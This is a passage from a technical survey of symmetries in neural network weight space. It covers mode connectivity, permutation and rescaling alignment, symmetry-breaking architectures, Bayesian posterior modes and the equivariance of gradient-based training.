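For VGG16, the barrier between two of the flattest solutions was still around 20% training error. The matching method may be partly responsible, because it makes a single pass from input to output, and single passes did badly in Ainsworth and colleagues' ImageNet test. On paths with one bend, the error for VGG16 stayed below 0.1%. Pittorino and colleagues built these paths by training the midpoint of two aligned networks until its error was near zero, then joining it to both networks by geodesics. The solutions therefore belong to one connected low-error set, even though the direct paths between them leave it. A bent path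 can also join different functions that fit the same data, so it doesn't show that its two ends are copies of each other.

Pittorino and colleagues repeated the study with binary networks, whose weights are all 1 or $-1$. These have the same sign-flip symmetry as tanh networks instead of a continuous rescaling symmetry. A path between two such networks flips, one at a time, the weights that differ. In shallow binary networks trained on synthetic data, barriers fell to zero as the number of parameters grew, and aligning the units made no significant difference. In deep binary networks trained on images, aligning the units lowered the barriers, but they remained large.

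The authors interpret these results to mean that the solution set is shaped like an octopus, with flat solutions in the middle and sharper ones along the arms. The ordering of distances and barriers is consistent with this shape, but a few pairs from three training methods are not enough to rule out others.

### Aligning two networks or many

In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) distinguish weak from strong linear connectivity. Under weak connectivity, every pair of networks has a permutation that removes the barrier between them, but the permutation may differ between pairs, so this is not enough to put many solutions in one region. Strong connectivity requires one permutation for each network, chosen so that all the barriers disappear at once.

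Three networks with two units each can show the difference. Suppose each unit has two incoming weights:

| Network | One unit | Other unit |
|---|---|---|
| A | $(1,0)$ | $(-1,0)$ |
| B | $(0.5,0.87)$ | $(-0.5,-0.87)$ |
| C | $(-0.5,0.87)$ | $(0.5,-0.87)$ |

By inner product, $(1,0)$ in A matches $(0.5,0.87)$ in B, which matches $(-0.5,0.87)$ in C. But $(-0.5,0.87)$ matches A's other unit, $(-1,0)$. Each pair of networks has a best match, but no way of ordering the units in each network agrees with all three matches. If these were the only matches that removed the barriers, the networks would be weakly connected but not strongly connected. In the quotient, a low-loss path would join each pair, but no region of sorted networks would contain all three paths as straight lines.

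Sharma and colleagues report that people often misquote the conjecture of Entezari and colleagues as the weak claim. The formal conjecture implies the strong claim if we assume that reordering the neurons of an SGD solution gives another SGD solution. Most earlier experiments tested only pairs of networks.

To test the strong claim, Sharma and colleagues trained three networks, A, B and C, aligned A and B separately with C, and then measured the barrier between A and B. This barrier fell as the networks became wider, but it stayed much higher than when they aligned A directly with B. The trend is compatible with their conjecture that strong connectivity holds for sufficiently wide networks. At the widths they tested, however, the permutations they found did not put all three networks in one region, though better permutations may exist.

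Their experiments show that one permutation can align more than two networks. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, they found a permutation that aligned two fully trained networks and applied it to earlier checkpoints from the same runs. The error barrier was 3–8% throughout training, compared with about 70% between the trained networks without alignment. The same permutation also aligned new runs that branched off the original two after about five epochs (passes through the training data).

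Matching can fail early in training even when a good permutation exists. Ainsworth and colleagues could not connect networks at that stage and described connectivity as emerging during training. Sharma and colleagues also found that weight matching failed on checkpoints from before about epoch 80, but the permutation from the end of training worked on those same checkpoints. Weight matching had missed it because the method relies on large weights, which appear only later in training.

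Ainsworth and colleagues aligned five MNIST networks by repeatedly matching each one to the average of the others, then averaged all five. The averaged network had a test loss of 0.073, compared with 0.111 to 0.153 for the original five, but its accuracy was slightly lower, at 98.3% compared with 98.5–98.7%. Pairwise tests can't establish that loss is low at the center of the group, because it could be low along every side of a triangle and high in the middle. But low loss at the center doesn't show that loss stays low between every pair, and MNIST is an easy task.

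*Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) criticises this way of merging because the average of unaligned networks may have a high loss, making it a poor target for matching. It proposes merging in pairs, so that eight networks become four, then two, then one. The final network is still an average of eight permuted networks, because permuting a merged network permutes both networks it was made from. A low final loss would therefore again be evidence about the average of all eight, not about every pair of them.

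### Width without permutations

Wider networks were easier to align in all these experiments. One common explanation is that there are more permutations to choose from in a wider network. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) found that sufficiently wide networks can connect without any matching.

They trained pairs of networks at 16 or 32 times the usual width and averaged the weights directly. The table gives the fall in test accuracy at the midpoint, in percentage points:

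| Network and data | Without permutation | With weight matching |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The results varied considerably between repetitions, so they don't establish that matching lowers accuracy. But they show that matching was unnecessary for these networks. Randomly permuting the units before averaging also kept accuracy high.

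A network with four hidden units can show how this is possible. Suppose that network A uses only units 1 and 2, network B uses only units 3 and 4, and all the weights of the unused units are zero. Averaging halves the weights into and out of every unit, so each unit contributes a quarter of what it did before. The midpoint network computes

$$\tfrac14\big(f_A(x)+f_B(x)\big).$$

It runs both networks side by side and adds their outputs. For a classifier, the factor of one quarter doesn't affect which class gets the highest score, but it makes the predictions less confident and can raise the loss. Ito and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the scores by a constant before computing the loss. With that correction, the loss barriers also came close to zero.

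Real networks don't divide the units this neatly, but the wide ones came close. Most units were barely active, the active units of two networks seldom overlapped, and each network's weights nearly cancelled the signals from the other. This pattern depended on strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. When Ito and colleagues reduced the weight decay from 0.003 to 0.0001, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 had large barriers again.

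In the four-unit example, $f_A$ and $f_B$ can be any two functions that classify the data well, even if they make different mistakes. A low barrier between wide networks therefore doesn't prove that they are copies of each other. The networks may have enough spare units to operate side by side, much as spare units can join permuted copies into one connected set.

Ito and colleagues' result does not account for the success of weight matching in Ainsworth and colleagues' experiments, where direct averaging performed badly and matching made a large difference. Ainsworth and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks with a weight decay of 0.0005, which may be too weak for the active units to separate on their own. Still, a low barrier after matching is better evidence that two networks are copies if random permutations leave the barrier high. Ito and colleagues tested only fairly simple image tasks,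 so it is unclear how often permutations stop mattering in large networks.

### Symmetries that permutations cannot align

Permutation matching can also fail because two networks differ by a continuous symmetry. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) analyse what permutations and continuous symmetries each contribute in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*. They start with linear networks, which have no activation function, and assume all weight matrices are square and invertible. With $l$ layers, the zero-loss set has $2^{l-1}$ separate pieces, regardless of the network's width.

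For two layers, all zero-loss networks have the same product $W_2W_1$, and they form two pieces, one where the determinant of $W_1$ is positive and one where it is negative. No path of exact solutions joins the pieces, because the determinant would have to pass through zero. Swapping two hidden units exchanges two rows of $W_1$, which reverses the sign of the determinant and moves the network to the other piece. A path of exact solutions therefore joins any two solutions after a suitable permutation. The path usually curves, so the straight line between them may still have a high loss barrier.

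Rescaling can make the barrier on the straight line as high as we like. In the scalar unit with target 1, both $(1,1)$ and $(c,1/c)$ are exact solutions. At their midpoint, the product of the weights is

$$\frac{(1+c)(1+1/c)}{4}=\frac{2+c+1/c}{4}.$$

For $c=10$ this is about 3, and for $c=100$ it is about 25.5, although the correct value is 1. Permutations can't reduce this error because there is only one unit. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues prove that the barrier can also be unbounded in many deeper networks, even if we can reorder the last hidden layer. They do not rule out that reordering other layers as well could lower the barrier.

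Normalising both scalar networks to $(1,1)$ removes the barrier. But normalisation had little effect on barrier height in the networks that Pittorino and colleagues trained, probably because training seldom produces such different scales. In the scalar unit, gradient descent with small steps nearly conserves $u^2-v^2$. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues also prove that the barrier between rescaled copies is bounded if the weights are bounded.

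Continuous symmetries are likely to matter more in transformers, where a head's query and key matrices affect the output only through their product. If a head of width 1 has a query weight and a key weight both equal to 1, changing both to $-1$ leaves their product unchanged. At the midpoint between these settings, both weights are zero, so the head gives equal attention to every position regardless of the text. Reordering the heads can't prevent this. For wider heads, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues show that the straight line between two equivalent settings can pass arbitrarily far from every other equivalent setting.

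Aligning transformers requires choosing a matrix for each head, as well as an order for the heads and the feedforward units. If we allow only rotations and reflections, a standard matrix calculation gives the closest match for a single head. General invertible matrices can also stretch the weights, so the choice of scale matters. Any reordering of the residual stream's coordinates must be the same in every layer.

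Even a correct alignment may leave a barrier between networks that have learned different things. According to Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, Juneja and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuned (further trained) language models without linear connections between them had different strategies for generalising. Different unit orders are unlikely to explain barriers between networks that start from the same pretrained model, because such networks usually keep their units in corresponding positions.

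## Networks and posterior samplers with the symmetries removed

When a barrier remains between two aligned networks, the matching method may have failed to find the right permutation. Networks without interchangeable units need no matching, so this uncertainty doesn't arise. In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) built such networks in two ways and repeated several standard experiments with them.

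### Two ways to break the symmetries

One method freezes part of each unit. Before training, it picks a random subset of the unit's incoming weights, a different subset for each unit, and sets them to random constants that training cannot change. The layer's weights become

$$W'=M\odot W+(1-M)\odot F,$$

where $M$ has a 1 in every trainable position and a 0 in every frozen one, $W$ holds the trainable weights, $F$ holds constants with standard deviation $\kappa$, and $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. Two units can no longer trade places, because each would need the other's constants.

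The two-unit network $\theta=(1,1,2;\;3,-2,-1)$ shows how much freezing this takes. Suppose we freeze only the incoming weights, at 1 and 3. The plain swap is now impossible, but we can swap the units and then rescale them, which gives $(1,-\tfrac23,-3;\;3,3,\tfrac23)$. This network has the same frozen weights and computes the same function. Freezing one weight per unit has used up the rescaling symmetry and left a version of the swap in place. If we also freeze the biases, at 1 and $-2$, both symmetries disappear, but so do most of the functions. The network can now compute only

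$$v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)+v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-2),$$

a two-dimensional family, whereas the quotient of the original network has four dimensions.

Freezing weights can therefore lose functions, because it keeps only a slice of weight space, whereas taking a quotient keeps every function and counts it once. Freezing also removes many more parameters than the symmetries require. In the fully connected network that Lim and colleagues trained on MNIST, with three hidden layers of 512 units, it removes 100,864 of 935,434 parameters, while a ReLU network of this shape has only 1,536 rescaling directions.

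Lim and colleagues prove that wide enough networks with frozen weights can still approximate any continuous function, as long as the number of frozen weights per unit grows more slowly than the fourth root of the width. The MNIST network has 64 frozen weights per hidden unit at width 512, and the fourth root of 512 is only about 4.8, so the theorem gives little reason to expect that this network can do the same.

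The other method changes the activation. Lim and colleagues replace the usual one with FiGLU,

$$\sigma(z)=\eta(Fz)\odot z,$$

where $\eta$ is the sigmoid function and $F$ is a fixed random matrix. Each unit's output now passes through a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on all the units in the layer, and $F$ treats every unit differently. They prove that for almost every $F$, neither reordering nor rescaling the units' inputs has the same effect as reordering or rescaling their outputs. Their uniqueness theorem for the weights needs a stronger condition, which rules out every invertible linear map, and they don't prove that FiGLU meets it.

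### Barriers without matching

Lim and colleagues trained at least five pairs of networks of each kind. The two networks in each asymmetric pair had the same constants. The table shows how far the test loss at the midpoint exceeds the average of the two ends. The graph neural network in the last row classifies papers in a citation network by combining each paper's features with those of its neighbours.

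| Network and data | Standard | Standard, after matching | FiGLU | Frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.19 | about 0 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| ResNet20, 8 times as wide | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Graph neural network | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

On the last three tasks, averaging networks with frozen weights worked better than matching standard networks and then averaging them. FiGLU helped less than matching did.

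The low barriers don't come from the networks being close together. In one set of runs with the graph network, freezing weights reduced the average distance per parameter only slightly, from 0.000174 to 0.000159, while the barrier fell from 1.45 to 0.07. In a large collection of small ResNets, the networks with frozen weights were farther apart than the standard ones.

Lim and colleagues also measured the training loss of 300 small ResNets of each kind along the straight line from each network's initial weights to its trained weights. The loss fell at every step for 26% of the standard networks, 87% of the FiGLU networks (excluding 24 whose training diverged) and all of the networks with frozen weights.

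### Lost symmetry or a different network?

The barriers fall only if the constants are large. Lim and colleagues give an example in which the constants have a standard deviation of 1 and the trainable weights have a standard deviation of about 0.03. If 64 of a unit's 512 incoming weights are frozen at the larger scale, they make up about 99% of the squared length of its incoming weight vector. Both networks in a pair have the same constants, so corresponding units respond almost alike before training.

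In the two-unit example with everything frozen except the outgoing weights, the squared loss is a convex function of those weights, so no barrier can separate two solutions. Real networks with frozen weights lie between this extreme and a standard network. Their smooth loss may come partly from hidden units whose roles are largely fixed before training. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the large constants could change training in ways unrelated to symmetry.

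Several of their results suggest that removing exact symmetry is not enough. Their proof that no reordering symmetry remains covers only constants equal to zero, but they report that large nonzero constants are important for connectivity. When they tried to break the permutation symmetry of a ResNet20 by fixing its biases at different values, the barriers were between 3.8 and 10.6, higher than the standard network's 3.3. A likely reason is that units with slightly different constants can still take over each other's roles if the trainable weights adjust. Near-copies then replace the exact copies, cause the same trouble for averaging, and take up a similar amount of weight space.

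Another experiment trained networks to predict an image classifier's accuracy from its weights. The predictions were better for classifiers with frozen weights, even when the predictor ignored the order of the units. For one such predictor, $R^2$ rose from 0.86 to 0.94. Removing permutation symmetry can't explain this improvement, so freezing must have changed something else.

Lim and colleagues checked two other explanations. Narrowing the standard networks until they had as many trainable parameters as the frozen ones made little difference to the accuracy predictions or to Bayesian training. Changing how quickly the learning rate rises at the start of training didn't alter the ranking of the barriers. A more direct control would keep both the large constants and the permutation symmetry by giving all the units in a layer the same constants in the same positions. The paper doesn't report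 such a test, and one difficulty with it is that the units would start out nearly identical.

The results for the line from initial to trained weights are even harder to attribute to symmetry. Both ends come from the same run, and reordering the units in the same way at both ends leaves the loss curve unchanged, so misordered units are not an obvious cause of the bumps in standard networks.

None of these experiments measures the low-loss set's share of weight space. The networks with frozen weights took longer to train, even though the loss between their solutions was smoother. A standard ResNet reached 70% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 11 epochs on average, while the most heavily frozen versions took up to 72.

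### Copies in the posterior

Bayesian methods keep a distribution over weight vectors, called the posterior, instead of a single trained network. A vector's posterior density depends on its prior probability and how well it explains the data. Permutations and sign flips change neither factor under the usual Gaussian prior, so each peak, or mode, of the posterior for a network with one layer of $M$ tanh units has the $M!\,2^M$ copies counted earlier. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023) calculates that 128 units give about $1.3\times10^{254}$ copies.

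A Bayesian network makes predictions by averaging over the posterior. Let $\mathcal E$ be the set of symmetry operations and $\Theta_0$ a region with one representative of each orbit. Wiese and colleagues show that

$$\int_\Theta p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\,d\theta=|\mathcal E|\int_{\Theta_0}p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\,d\theta,$$

apart from a residual set, usually negligible, of weight vectors that some operation leaves unchanged. The region $\Theta_0$ contains only $1/|\mathcal E|$ of the posterior probability, and the factor in front makes up for this, just as the factorials cancelled out of the low-loss share.

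Some samplers impose constraints that keep them in one such region. Others run without constraints, and the user may map the samples to representatives afterwards. Wiese and colleagues describe the smaller region as a drastic reduction of the space to sample, but the restriction can only help a sampler that would otherwise spend time moving between copies. It does not help independent draws, just as it does not help random search.

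The copies do matter when we summarise the samples weight by weight. For example, the average of $\theta$ and its swapped version is the midpoint network from the previous section, which no longer fits the training example. In *A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry*, Xiao, Liu and Bamler (2024) measured the effect on accuracy in a network with 512 hidden units trained on MNIST. They took 1,000 samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampler that uses gradients to move through weight space, and separately trained an ensemble of five networks. They replaced each collection with a Gaussian that has a separate mean and variance for each weight. The table gives the test accuracy before and after matching every sample's units to those of one reference sample.

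| | HMC | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Original samples | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| Gaussian without matching | 11.1% | 52.3% |
| Gaussian after matching | 82.3% | 97.7% |

Misordered units were clearly the main reason the unmatched Gaussians failed. The remaining gap for HMC doesn't show that its samples compute different functions. Xiao and colleagues suspect that matching works less well between samples with different losses, and a Gaussian with independent weights also discards the correlations between them.

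Many weights had a standard deviation close to 1 in the HMC samples, the same as under the prior, and matching didn't change this. The data had barely constrained these weights. Their freedom to vary makes the low-loss set larger, but it is unrelated to the order of the units.

### Fitting one mode

Variational inference avoids sampling by fitting a simple distribution, often a single Gaussian, to the posterior. Lim and colleagues expected it to work better with asymmetric networks, since one Gaussian can't cover many modes. After 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, freezing weights raised test accuracy from 56.4% to 57.1% for an 8-layer fully connected network and from 13.5% to 55.2% for a 16-layer one. ResNet110 gained 1.7 percentage points, and ResNet20 didn't improve.

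Copies alone don't explain why the 16-layer network failed, because the 8-layer network also has an enormous number of them and trained normally. In fact, well-separated copies shouldn't hinder this kind of fit at all. Variational inference minimises the KL divergence from the fitted distribution $q$ to the posterior $p$. If the posterior consists of $K$ equal copies and $q$ stays within one of them, with $p_1$ the posterior restricted to that copy, then

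$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_1)+\ln K.$$

The extra term is the same for every such $q$, so it doesn't change which $q$ fits best. Copies can interfere when they overlap or when $q$ is still broad enough to cover several of them. But for the 16-layer network, it seems at least as likely that the large constants helped signals pass through many layers.

### Modes that remain

Once the copies are gone, the remaining modes show whether the posterior contains more than one kind of solution. Wiese and colleagues searched for such modes by running many independent sampling chains and keeping one sample from each. To decide how many chains to run, they assumed three functionally different modes, which a chain would reach with probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%. They calculated that 1,274 chains would then find all three with about 99% probability.

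The figure of 1,274 chains is very cautious. The probability that $n$ chains all miss the rarest mode is $0.92^n$, which falls below 1% at 56 chains, and the other two modes add almost nothing to the risk of missing one. With 1,274 chains, the sampler would very probably find any given mode that each chain has at least a 0.4% chance of reaching. But the mode probabilities are assumptions, and no fixed number of chains can rule out even rarer modes.

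The experiments used tanh networks with either one hidden layer of three units or three hidden layers of 16. Across nine datasets, the many-chain method predicted test data at least as well as both a single long chain and an ensemble of ten networks in 16 of 18 comparisons. The many-chain and single-chain methods didn't use equal computation, since each of the 1,274 chains needed 1,024 warm-up steps. Their comparison shows a benefit of many starting points, which doesn't require removing any symmetry. On one dataset, the larger network's predictive distribution had settled by 1,274 samples, although each of its modes has about $2.6\times10^{54}$ copies.

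For the three-unit network, Wiese and colleagues removed the sign flips and permutations, which produce 48 equivalent versions of each solution. On one synthetic dataset, a single mode remained, so the posterior was one function and its copies, up to small variations. On another, three modes remained, and each fitted the data with a visibly different curve. An approximation centred on a single mode would have missed the other two. Whether the solution set amounts to copies of one function can therefore depend on the data, even when the architecture stays the same.

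These results cover only finite symmetry groups. For ReLU networks, Wiese and colleagues suggest that one set of representatives is still enough because integrating over any other set gives the same result. This argument fails under a Gaussian prior, whose density changes along a rescaling orbit.

Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, examine this difference between the two symmetries. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which permutation preserves and rescaling does not. They prove that, apart from degenerate cases, the rescalings of a network include exactly one with the smallest sum. For a scalar unit with weights $(u,v)$ and a scale factor $e^t$, the sum is

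$$u^2e^{2t}+v^2e^{-2t},$$

which is strictly convex in $t$. For the target 1, the minimum is the flattest copy, $(1,1)$. In principle, weight decay could therefore pick out a representative by itself. But when Laurent and colleagues trained small image classifiers with weight decay, none of them reached the minimum, so rescaling still contributed to the spread of the solutions.

### How often independent runs agree

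In each of three settings, Laurent and colleagues also trained many networks from independent starting points and used 1,000 of them to estimate the posterior. The smallest network, OptuNet, had 392 parameters and classified handwritten digits. The other two settings used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and on TinyImageNet, which has 200.

The researchers removed the symmetries by scaling every unit's weights to length 1 and sorting the units, then measured how well various approximations matched the distribution of the trained weights. Approximations built around ten training runs matched it better than those built around one. For the Laplace approximation on CIFAR-100, the discrepancy fell from 7.0 with one run to 4.3 with ten, on the paper's scale. This suggests that the runs did not all end at copies of one network, since a single run should otherwise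 have done nearly as well as ten once the symmetries were removed.

However, the order that sorting produces can be unstable. Laurent and colleagues sort units by their largest weight, and in ResNet-18 this order kept changing while the learning rate was high. Two networks that compute almost the same function can have different orders and therefore distant representatives, which makes the runs look more varied than they are.

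Comparing predictions avoids this problem. For pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, Laurent and colleagues computed the mutual information, which measures how far two networks' predictions diverge from their average and is zero if they agree completely. The values varied very little from pair to pair, with no sign of near-duplicates. The researchers call the probability of training two similar networks "extremely low" but give no rate. 1,000 networks form 499,500 pairs, so a match rate of one in a thousand would have meant about 500 matches.

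The disagreement varied more across pairs for OptuNet, and a noticeable fraction of pairs differed only half as much as the average pair. Laurent and colleagues conclude that small networks have a high chance of reaching similar functions, but they don't report how often two runs coincide, even for OptuNet.

Ensemble accuracy also indicates that the larger networks compute different functions. Averaging the predictions of ten copies of one function would return the same predictions. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the dropout method, which averages predictions made with random units switched off, reached 69.3% accuracy with one run and 75.5% with ten. The runs must have made different predictions on enough images for averaging to correct many errors. The low-loss set that training reaches there contains many functions, which would remain separate points even if every permutation and rescaling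 were removed.

These frequencies describe where training ends and need not match the functions' shares of weight space or of the exact posterior. The symmetric copies don't cause a mismatch. Laurent and colleagues prove that under the usual initialisation schemes, SGD is equally likely to end at any reordering of a given network. Xiao and colleagues saw the same symmetry in practice. They swapped units in a copy of a network's initial weights, trained both versions on differently ordered data, and then looked for the permutation that matched the results. It needed almost exactly as many swaps as they had made at the start. So the starting weights largely determine which copy a run reaches, but training can still reach some functions more or less often than their share of weight space suggests.

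## Whether the training target should be judged small in the quotient

Common training algorithms treat all units in a layer alike, so the order of the units at the start of training largely determines which copy a run reaches. We can therefore describe training without labelling the units. We can't ignore scales in the same way, which affects how we compare the target of training with its basin of attraction.

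### Training without unit labels

Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the units of a network. Reordering doesn't change the loss, so $L(P\theta)=L(\theta)$ for every weight vector $\theta$. Differentiating both sides gives

$$P^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla L(P\theta)=\nabla L(\theta).$$

The transpose of a permutation matrix is its inverse, so $\nabla L(P\theta)=P\,\nabla L(\theta)$. One step of gradient descent from the reordered network then gives

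$$P\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(P\theta)=P\big(\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)\big).$$

Reordering the units and then training has the same result as training and then reordering them. Mathematicians call this property equivariance.

*Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (Piven, Eitan and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which SGD and Adam are also equivariant. The loss on each batch and the stopping rule must not depend on the order of the units, interchangeable weights must share settings such as the learning rate, and the optimiser's internal state must start at zero. If a fixed dropout mask switches off the same units throughout training, equivariance holds only for reorderings that preserve the mask.

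Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. In *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025) treat these averages as part of the unit, so the averages move with the unit when units are swapped. Under this convention, the paper proves that Adam is equivariant too.

Training therefore defines a process on the permutation quotient. For a given sequence of batches, the current orbit determines the next one, regardless of how the units are ordered.

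Equivariance also limits how units can merge. Two identical units receive identical updates, so they stay identical. If the gradient changes by at most $K$ times the distance between two weight vectors, we can compare a network with a copy in which two units have traded places. If $d$ is the distance between those units before a step and $d'$ is the distance after it, this comparison gives

$$(1-\eta K)\,d\;\le\;d'\;\le\;(1+\eta K)\,d.$$

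Different units can't merge in one step if the learning rate $\eta$ is below $1/K$, and merged units can't split at any learning rate. Near the current weights, $K$ is roughly the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Gradient descent often drives this eigenvalue to about $2/\eta$, so ordinary training can enter the range where merging is possible.

Yang and colleagues tested this on an MNIST network whose units started on the surface of a sphere. The set of units kept the topology of a sphere when the learning rate was small, but its topology could change when the rate was large. The network learned the task in both cases. When units merge, the network moves to an orbit in the quotient that has fewer copies.

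### No preferred copy

Equivariance explains the result of Laurent and colleagues that SGD is equally likely to end at any reordering of a given network. A reordered start is as likely as the original, and training from it ends at the reordered network. *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs* (2018) had already made this argument for fully connected networks with independent starting weights. Piven and colleagues extend it to mixtures of training recipes, provided each recipe has the symmetry. The result concerns probabilities, so a finite collection of trained networks need not look symmetric.

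Suppose we count only sorted networks as the target. For a layer of $n$ different units, a run from a random start then ends in the target with probability at most $1/n!$. For the digit classifier with two layers of 512 units, this bound is about one in $10^{2333}$. Suppose instead that a run from a random start ends in the target with probability one. It then also ends in each reordering of the target with probability one, and so in the intersection of all these reorderings, which consists of whole orbits. Any target that training reliably reaches from random starts must therefore contain whole orbits, and training ends outside those orbits with probability zero.

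We could keep the target to one copy and also shrink the basin to only the starting points from which training ends at a sorted network. By equivariance, these make up $1/n!$ of the full basin, just as the sorted solutions make up $1/n!$ of the full target, so the factor cancels when we compare the two, as it did for the share of the low-loss set.

If someone swaps two units in the middle of a run, training continues towards the swapped solution and doesn't return to the sorted one. *The ground of optimization* requires a system to keep moving towards its target after such a perturbation, so the target has to include all the copies, not only the sorted one.

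### What gradient flow conserves

Rescaling breaks this argument. Let $S$ be the diagonal matrix that rescales a unit. The loss is still the same, but the transpose of $S$ is not its inverse, so the gradient changes to

$$\nabla L(S\theta)=S^{-1}\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

A weight that becomes ten times larger has a gradient ten times smaller. Training from the rescaled network therefore doesn't produce the rescaled result.

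Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, makes the difference precise. Let $w$ be a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias, and let $v$ be its outgoing weights. The loss at $(\alpha w,v/\alpha)$ is the same for every positive $\alpha$. Differentiating with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha=1$ gives

$$w\cdot\nabla_wL-v\cdot\nabla_vL=0.$$

Under gradient flow, $\dot w=-\nabla_wL$ and $\dot v=-\nabla_vL$, so

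$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\lVert w\rVert^2-\lVert v\rVert^2\big)=-2\big(w\cdot\nabla_wL-v\cdot\nabla_vL\big)=0.$$

Under gradient flow, the difference between the squared lengths of each unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors stays constant. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove this for deep networks, including at points where the ReLU has no derivative.

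With finite steps, the difference between the matrices' squared lengths drifts slowly. In one experiment, a network with three weight matrices was trained for 10,000 steps, and their squared lengths went from about 10, 1 and 0.1 to 55.50, 45.65 and 45.46. The difference between the first two grew only from about 9 to 9.85, but their ratio fell from about 10 to 1.2, so the layers looked nearly balanced even though the original difference was still there.

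The conserved difference can change which function training finds. Take a network with two inputs and two scalar units, each of which reads only one input:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1x_1)+v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_2x_2).$$

Suppose we use gradient flow to train the network $f(x) = u_1v_1x_1 + u_2v_2x_2$ on a single example with inputs $(1,1)$ and desired output 1. If all four weights start at 0.1, each unit ends up contributing 0.5 to the output. If we first multiply $u_1$ by 10 and divide $v_1$ by 10, the network starts with the same function, but the final contributions are about 0.96 and 0.04. On the new input $(1,0)$, the first trained network outputs 0.5 and the second outputs about 0.96.

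These two starts are the same point in the rescaling quotient, so the quotient omits information that affects training. For networks with one hidden layer, the missing information is exactly the conserved differences. Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024), in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, show that if a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both nonzero, then for any chosen difference, exactly one rescaling of the unit produces it. An orbit and one difference per unit therefore identify a single weight vector.

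Some continuous symmetries behave more like permutations. Du and colleagues show that gradient flow conserves a matrix, rather than one number per unit, when no activation separates two layers. The same calculation applies to an attention head's value and output matrices, which affect the function only through their product. For a head of width 32, the symmetry has 1,024 dimensions, and the conserved matrix has 528 independent entries. The other 496 dimensions are rotations, which preserve distances. Gradient descent therefore commutes with them, and independent Gaussian starting weights of equal variance are as likely as any rotated version of them. Adam doesn't commute with general rotations because it adjusts each coordinate separately.

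### Starts that cannot reach the optimum

Sometimes the conserved difference prevents training from succeeding. One example is the scalar unit $f(x)=v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ux)$ with input 1 and desired output $-1$. The initial weights $(u,v)=(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ both give the function $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$.

From $(2,1)$, gradient flow keeps $u^2-v^2=3$. The outgoing weight $v$ can become negative, and the unit reaches the correct output near $(1.82,-0.55)$. From $(1,2)$, gradient flow keeps $v^2-u^2=3$, so $v$ cannot fall below $\sqrt3$. As a result, $u$ falls to zero, the unit dies, and the output stays at 0.

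Nurisso and colleagues study this obstruction in networks with one hidden layer, several inputs and one output. A unit whose outgoing weight is larger in magnitude than its incoming weight vector can't change the sign of its output under gradient flow. A group of $m$ such units has $2^m$ possible sign patterns, and no path that keeps the conserved differences fixed connects one pattern to another. Many of these patterns are equivalent after permutation and rescaling, because only the number of positive signs matters. Ten such units have 1,024 sign patterns but only 11 possible numbers of positive signs. Counting equivalent patterns as one therefore greatly reduces the apparent obstruction but doesn't remove it.

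In one experiment, a two-unit network was trained to compute $-(x_1+x_2)$ from 8,000 examples with inputs between 0 and 1. In one run, both outgoing weights started positive and neither could change sign, so the output could never become negative and the network failed. In another run, the second unit's incoming weight vector had a slightly larger norm than its outgoing weight. That outgoing weight changed sign, and the network learned the function. Rescaling alone can turn a starting point of the kind that failed into one where an outgoing weight can change sign.

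A more realistic test used a breast cancer dataset, with two to nine hidden units and 100 random starts for each setting. Average test loss fell as more units were free to change sign. The number of free units mattered more than their proportion, so adding constrained units was not a good substitute for adding free ones.

This obstruction is unlikely in wide networks with many inputs and standard initialisation, because few units start with an outgoing weight vector longer than their incoming one. The theorem also covers only gradient flow in networks with one hidden layer. Large steps, SGD and Adam can break the conservation law. The scalar unit still shows that a basin can contain some members of a rescaling orbit and exclude others.

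### Weight decay and rescaling-invariant training

Weight decay makes the conserved difference fade. If it adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\lVert w\rVert^2-\lVert v\rVert^2\big)=-2\lambda\big(\lVert w\rVert^2-\lVert v\rVert^2\big).$$

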